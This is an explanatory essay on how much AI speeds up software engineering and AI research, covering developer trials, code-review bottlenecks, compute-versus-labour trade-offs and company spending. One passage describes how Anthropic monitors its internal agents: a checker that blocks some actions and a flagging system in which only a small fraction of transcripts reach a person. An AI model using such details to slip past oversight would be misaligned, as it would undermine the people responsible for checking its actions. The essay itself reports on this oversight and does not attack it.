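Engineers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same proportion, their 4× estimate should be about 2.7×. The people and tools were different, so this is only a guide to how large the error could be.

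METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both results are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part, which METR attributes mainly to their reluctance to work without AI and partly to its cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

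Studies of ordinary work avoid this problem, but the lack of random assignment makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for checking before it joins the shared code. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

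Much else changed at the company in those months, so He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46×, which compares each developer only with coworkers in the same month. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. Together, these estimates leave the direction of the effect more certain than its size.

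The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Their gains depended heavily on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, got slower. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

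*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens to the extra code. It compares more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and estimates the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
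|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how readily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, their formula becomes:

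Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the result, X is what AI supplies and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. With H unchanged, doubling X raises Y by 21%, and multiplying X by ten raises it by 26%. Increasing X further would not noticeably raise Y.

The number of new apps has risen in most of the four app marketplaces Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The drop-off between release and use could be smaller inside an AI company, where a program that processes training data is useful as soon as a colleague runs it.

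### Amdahl's law and code review

Amdahl's law, which limits how far agents can speed up research that people direct, limits engineering work in the same way. Suppose a job takes 40 hours and agents make 80% of them, or 32 hours, ten times faster. The speedup is:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6

If agents cut 32 hours of a 40-hour job to 3.2, the job takes 11.2 hours because the other 8 hours don't change. Even if the agents were instant, those 8 hours would remain, so the job can't become more than five times faster.

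Code review can easily take those 8 hours. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on it. To get the full 3.6× out of a 40-hour week, a developer who used to review for 8 hours would have to review for almost 29. A developer who sticks to 8 hours can check only as much code as before, so the extra code agents write has to wait or go through with less checking.

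At the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the extra code was approved without comment or got no human review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because there were so many more pull requests, each reviewer still commented on about as many as before.

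Agents can also make each review harder. In Newman's survey, 60% of respondents said they now get overly large pull requests more often, and 13% said less often. Nearly half said that authors are more often unable to explain or justify a change, about twice as many as said this happens less often. One interviewee used to read a reliable colleague's code less rigorously, but now has to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it. If such problems raised the review time in the example from 8 hours to 12, the speedup would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

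### What automated review changes

Automated review could raise the limit. Suppose agents take over half of the reviewing and do that half ten times faster too. Only 4 of the original 40 hours then depend on people, and the speedup becomes:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

The maximum rises from 5 to 10. But the company saves this time only if people stop reading the code that agents have checked. If they still read all of it and also check the agents' comments, review takes longer than before.

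Developers like automated review but still struggle to keep up with the volume of reviews. In Newman's survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who had used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who hadn't, probably because developers with the most to review are the most inclined to try it. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that automated review is enough to clear the queue.

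It is also unclear how much a company can safely leave to AI tools. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so a third is a good result for an additional check. But the estimate doesn't show how many of the bugs that people normally catch would get past the automated reviewer, which a company needs to know before it removes the human reviewers.

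He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as automated review spread from 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. They warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. For example, it would not have captured the PyTorch bug that disrupted GPT-4.5's training until somebody found the bug.

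The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, which makes a free operating system, require human review of every change. In AI development, a sensible way to decide which code people should review is by how much damage an undetected error would do. A mistake in a program that draws charts wastes an afternoon, but one in the code that adds up a model's corrections could spoil weeks of training.

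### Specifying, directing, reviewing and securing

Engineers now spend less time writing code and more time deciding what it should do. At Anthropic they supply the goal and often leave the method to Claude, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. In Newman's survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards questions of design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. This shift is easier because agents fix small errors, and it is also necessary because nobody has time to read every line.

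Directing agents has become a job of its own. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system checks actions agents have already taken and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, these go to further automated review, and only about 50 a week reach a person. People can review so few that much of the skill lies in designing the system that chooses which transcripts they see.

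More code also means more to protect and keep running. Anthropic has moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Even useful agents add to this work. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software in its first weeks of looking, and repairing them is now the slow step. Security is also hard to hand over to an experiment loop, because a system that nobody has broken into yet gets the same score whether it is safe or just lucky.

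### Hiring and entry-level work

A company that gets more from each engineer might hire fewer engineers or take on more work. In April 2025, Tobias Lütke told Shopify's staff to show that AI could not do a job before they asked for more people. The company in He's study seems to have expanded instead. Its pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its pull requests per developer 2.09-fold, so about one and a half times as many people were submitting code as before. Some of them may have been managers returning to programming, since managers gained more from AI than any other group. Two companies can't establish a trend, but they show that higher output per engineer need not mean a smaller team.

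The work new engineers usually start with is the easiest to hand to agents. Anthropic describes a typical career as moving from tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a button, to goals the engineer works out how to reach, and finally to deciding which problems are worth working on. Claude is weakest at the choices senior staff make, but it now succeeds on about 90% of trivial and routine coding tasks. Employers therefore have less reason to hire beginners for such tasks, though they still need some if they want experienced engineers later. Early-career hiring of developers had already declined by 2025, before agents were this capable, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

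Beginners who do get hired benefit from the tools, but perhaps less than senior engineers do. In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The same study cites a later version of Daniotti's study as finding that the gains went mostly to experienced developers. Employers also have more trouble judging beginners, because AI helps anyone produce work that looks competent. Amazon has banned AI in interviews for this reason.

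Beginners may also learn less on the job. Experienced engineers have long used code review to teach newer ones. In Newman's survey, 62% said reviewing now feels less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed, and half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to code. An engineer who pastes a reviewer's comments into an agent may learn nothing from the correction it makes. One interviewee described himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

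### Can engineers still check the work?

If engineers stop writing code, they may gradually lose the ability to tell whether an agent's code is right. He et al. cite research suggesting that this ability is concentrated among experienced developers, that access to AI widens the gap between them and less experienced developers, and that long reliance on AI can erode the skill. Their source for the last claim is a conceptual framework, which explains how the skill could erode but doesn't measure how often it does.

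Just over half of the respondents to Newman's survey said they had less patience and focus for code review. They were split on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. Some interviewees were reluctant to automate their reviews fully because reading other people's changes was how they knew what was happening in the product. Reviewers will miss errors if they are tired, which rest and a lighter load would help, or if they have lost their skill, which they would need practice to regain. It is hard to distinguish the two causes with a survey.

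A company could measure reviewing skill directly by planting known faults in real pull requests and recording which ones reviewers find without AI. Repeating the test every few months would show whether heavy users of agents were getting worse, provided the faults stayed equally hard to find. The test should include faults that trigger no error or warning, such as a setting that has no effect, because automatic checks are most likely to miss those.

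Until companies do this, they have mostly anecdotes to go on. One Anthropic employee wrote that on good days everything is automated, and the automation is better than they could ever be. On other days everything breaks, they can't see why, and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer in that position can still give an agent instructions, but has little basis for judging its explanation of what went wrong.

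## Dividing a budget between engineers and chips

An AI company with another million dollars can hire engineers or rent more chips. If chips can do the engineers' work, it should buy whichever gives more progress for the money. But if each is of little use without the other, it has to keep the two in proportion, because a shortage of either will hold up the research. The elasticity of substitution is economists' measure of how easily one can replace the other. It also helped explain why AI tools raised the volume of code far more than the number of releases.

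### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research, and L is skilled labour, from people or from agents good enough to replace them. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute, and labour gets the remaining 1 − γ. Compute and labour are substitutes when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, K^γ × L^(1−γ). Doubling both inputs doubles F for any σ.

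Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and the company adds labour without adding compute. With σ at 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so ten times the labour gives:

F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

In the last row, adding labour can at most double research effort, while the other two rows have no such limit. A company is unlikely to hire 100 times as many engineers, but it might run 100 times as many agents, and research effort would then depend heavily on the elasticity.

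Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) sets σ to 1 and gives computing a weight of 0.20 and labour 0.80. Ten times the labour would then raise output 6.3-fold, compared with 3.2-fold with equal weights. But the weights come from the share of income that US research organisations in general pay to their staff, and AI companies spend much more heavily on computers.

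### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and labour for the research it wants to do. As compute gets cheaper relative to staff, the company should use more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. They found a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour replace each other easily. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company with that σ would use about 380 times as much compute per employee, compared with ten times as much if σ were 1.

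Their second estimate changes what they count. A laboratory that wants to know whether an idea will work in its next large model may have to test it at close to that model's size, and models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Training compute is what the company uses to train its models that year. The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

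The same history can support both answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, the largest models come to need 100 times as much compute, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. If we measure raw compute, the ratio of compute to labour has risen a hundredfold after a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies an elasticity of 2. If we instead count full-size experiments, each one costs ten times as much as before, but the company still runs the same number per employee. It hasn't replaced any experiments with labour, which implies an elasticity of 0.

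The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second estimate. They also had to use total headcount instead of the number of researchers, fill in many wages from job adverts and salary websites, and guess which chips each company was using.

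The first estimate isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which would make the inputs mild complements. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but the assumption about research compute affects those checks too.

An older study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), found an answer in between. It compared computer vision models by their training compute and their builders' track records, and its estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1. However, it measured only final training runs, so it doesn't show how many experiments each team needed.

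How much compute labour can replace depends heavily on how far builders can trust small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but a researcher who finds a way to get the same answer from a run a tenth of the size can do ten times as many experiments with the same compute. This seems easier for some questions than for others. Small models ranked training datasets in much the same order as large ones did, but small runs led Kaplan's team to the wrong split of compute between model size and training text. Labour can therefore probably replace more compute in work on data than in decisions about what to scale up.

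### Could better models pay for the next improvement?

If agents supply research labour, a better model does more research, which produces a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, derive their threshold for a self-sustaining loop, a 15% gain in research productivity per point of capability, from three quantities. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and the loop sustains itself if:

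return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. A lasting 10% rise in research effort would then eventually make algorithms about 10% more efficient. For the last quantity they use 6.5, the number of points a model gains each time the logarithm of its training compute rises by 1, and assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The middle quantity must therefore be more than:

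1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

If a one-point gain makes research 15% more productive, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point (0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1).

Their 9% estimate for the actual gain per point comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If those 16 points account for all of the fourfold output gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9%. Each point would then lead to a further 0.56 of a point. This loop would add to progress but would fade unless the company kept adding people or chips.

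Both percentages could easily be wrong. The fourfold figure measures people's output, but research effort also includes experimental compute. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and σ is 1, four times the labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or 2.9% per point. On the other hand, one recent estimate puts algorithmic progress at 10× a year. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough.

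Even if the loop did accelerate, the acceleration might not last. Agents are likely to improve some parts of training much faster than others, and Amdahl's law then applies to compute as it does to working time. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use one unit of compute, and agents can improve only the second. Making it ten times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, a gain of 1.8×. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 1.01. Some parts, such as utilisation, also have a fixed maximum. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until agents learn to improve whatever is holding it back.

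### Where the money goes

AI companies spend more on compute than on people, although few publish enough detail for an exact comparison. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to do so when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI extracted these figures from their documents, in millions of dollars:

| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
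| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Compute for research and development | 142 | 183 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |
| Staff as a share of total expenses | 15% | 23% |
| Staff as a share of staff plus research compute | 25% | 28% |

MiniMax and Z.ai both spent roughly three dollars on research compute for every dollar on staff. The staff figures seem to cover all employees, including those in sales and administration, so the share spent on researchers was probably even lower. Besiroglu and colleagues had calculated that an efficient company doing computer vision research would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute, while these two companies spent over 70%.

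Anthropic's accounts are newer but less detailed. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The other 42% covers staff, marketing and everything else, so staff must have cost less than that. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts compute and infrastructure spending at almost $9 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply total expenses of about $17 billion, so compute and infrastructure made up a little over half. The compute figures for both periods include chips used to answer customers' requests, which are not part of the research budget.

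OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Research and development accounted for $19 billion of the spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*, which relays the same Financial Times report. If Epoch AI's estimate of about $9 billion for research compute is accurate, compute took a little under half of the research budget. OpenAI hasn't published how much of the rest was pay.

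AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training their released models.

| Company | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Share for everything else |
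|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |

"Everything else" covers experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. The estimates have wide margins of error. For example, one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The shares also measure spending, not calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because jobs fail or nobody has started the next one. Engineers who fix this can run more experiments on the same budget.

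These figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar it spent on a final run, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed about 33 cents of research compute for every dollar of training. Some of the difference comes from different definitions of training. But the ratio may well have changed over the years, and if it has, neither of their elasticities is reliable.

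Companies also increasingly use compute for engineering labour. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that rents chips to run agents is buying something closer to engineers' time than to experiments, although its accounts record spending on agents and experiments alike as compute.

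### How few people can train a large model

In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 from April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked his staff how few people could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had helped lead the GPT-4.5 project, thought five to ten would be enough. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and most of the company's effort. Their colleague Daniel Selsam said just knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do again.

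The five to ten people would have OpenAI's software, data and clusters, which many others built and maintain. So the estimate shows how little new work a known model takes at a company that already has these. A new company would need more people or have to buy some of that work from suppliers.

Arcee AI, an American startup with about 30 employees, released Trinity Large in January 2026. It is an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active for each token. Pretraining on 17 trillion tokens took 33 days on 2,048 chips. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Arcee put the cost of the whole six-month effort, including salaries and the smaller models it built first, at $20 million. But DatologyAI prepared much of the training data and Prime Intellect provided the cluster, so Arcee's headcount leaves out a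 good deal of skilled labour.

MiniMax, which has released several large open models, had 385 employees in September 2025. The DeepSeek-V3 report names about 200 contributors, and Meta's Llama 3 paper names more than 500. These lists only roughly indicate team size because companies differ in whom they credit and some people contribute very little. Still, teams of very different sizes have trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A team of 30 can train one if it mostly follows methods that others have tested, but it needs far more people or help to find out which new methods work.

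### Meta's pay offers

Few companies had more chips than Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. He expected the company to have over 1.3 million graphics chips by the end of 2025. Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, and users found them weaker than the published scores had suggested. The version that did well in a popular public ranking was not the one people could download. Meta then delayed the largest model.

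That summer Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It also made very large offers to researchers at rival companies. Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people could expect such sums, and that they weren't simply signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Meta had doubled its offer to one 24-year-old researcher to about $250 million over four years.

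At $2 per chip-hour, that researcher's yearly pay would rent about 3,600 chips for a year, or less than 0.3% of the number Zuckerberg expected to own. If one person could make all of Meta's chips 0.3% more productive, the pay would be worth it. Zuckerberg argued similarly in July 2025 that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the 50 to 70 best researchers. He also said the people he was recruiting wanted as few staff and as many chips as possible.

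The offers show that Meta's leaders didn't expect more chips alone to solve their problem. They are weak evidence about the elasticity of substitution, because in the formula more compute makes each researcher more productive whether σ is above or below 1. They also don't show that a lack of skill caused Llama 4's problems, which could equally have come from poor management or a rushed release. Meta may have been paying partly for knowledge of unpublished methods, because researchers from rival laboratories know what those laboratories have tried. That knowledge loses value once others publish or rediscover the methods.

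We also can't tell from the offers what an ordinary engineer is worth. Meta was competing for a few dozen people, and what it had to pay for the last hire depended on how much its rivals would pay to keep that person. To judge whether Meta spent the money well, we would have to know how its later models would have turned out with the old team and the same chips.

### How quickly known methods spread

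Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best models overall by about four months. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail by up to a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Epoch AI suggests that a new training run alone might take three months, so a developer that waited for a rival's release would have about one month to work out what was new and do everything else. Open developers must therefore be working on many of the same ideas before the leading companies release their models.

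A rough calculation suggests that they also do better than their compute alone would predict. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.5× a year, and better methods have contributed roughly another 3×, for a combined gain of about 13.5× a year. At this rate, a company with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the compute would be about 11 months behind. A four-month lag would correspond to a compute gap of only 2.4×.

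The four-month lag may be short partly because followers learn directly from the leaders' models. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Leading companies may also hold back finished models for months, and followers may train for the tests used in the comparison. So the lag reflects copied outputs and release dates as well as methods, and the true lag in skill could be longer.

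Epoch AI doubts that what followers learn from the leaders can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If published methods worked without further testing, most of that spending would be unnecessary. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments than OpenAI. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

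### When to hire and when to buy chips

Suppose a builder can hire an engineer for $1 million a year, counting all expenses. Spending the same money on chips would increase the compute budget by some percentage. The engineer is the better choice if they would make the existing chips more productive by a larger percentage.

| Yearly compute budget | Improvement that pays for a $1 million engineer |
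|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% |
| $200 million | 0.5% |
| $9 billion | 0.011% |

The value of hiring depends on how much the next engineer would add, which is usually less than the average engineer adds. The largest companies already employ many engineers, who have made the obvious improvements, and a new one may spend months competing with colleagues for experimental compute. The last row, in which hiring looks almost always worthwhile for these companies, therefore probably overstates its value.

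Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to estimate this, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. Suppose they answer 20% more with twice the researchers and 60% more with twice the compute, at a company that spends $25 million on staff and $75 million on compute. The company can divide the logarithm of each gain by what it now spends on that input:

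researchers: ln 1.2/25 ≈ 0.0073; compute: ln 1.6/75 ≈ 0.0063

The next dollar does slightly more if it is spent on researchers, even though doubling the compute would produce three times the gain of doubling the number of researchers. Managers' guesses may be poor, so a company should check them against what happens when it moves some people or chips between teams.

At the frontier, another engineer is worth more than additional chips when there are too few people to make full use of the existing ones. Signs of this are low utilisation, jobs that fail overnight and are not restarted until morning, and finished experiments whose results nobody has had time to study. An engineer who can make small trials predict large runs is especially valuable, because every later experiment then needs less compute. Additional chips are worth more when researchers have well-designed tests ready but must wait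 weeks to run them, since another researcher would only make the queue longer.

A company following a known recipe should first make sure it has an employee or a trusted supplier to prepare the data, run the cluster, fix problems during training and evaluate the finished model. If any of these jobs is left uncovered, the company can waste a whole training run. Once they are covered, it should usually buy chips, because it can copy most of the methods within months, and each further engineer would have to save a large share of a small budget to justify a salary. It should still hire an engineer who can fix a specific problem that public code doesn't solve, such as poor speed on its own cluster, if the fix would save more than the salary.
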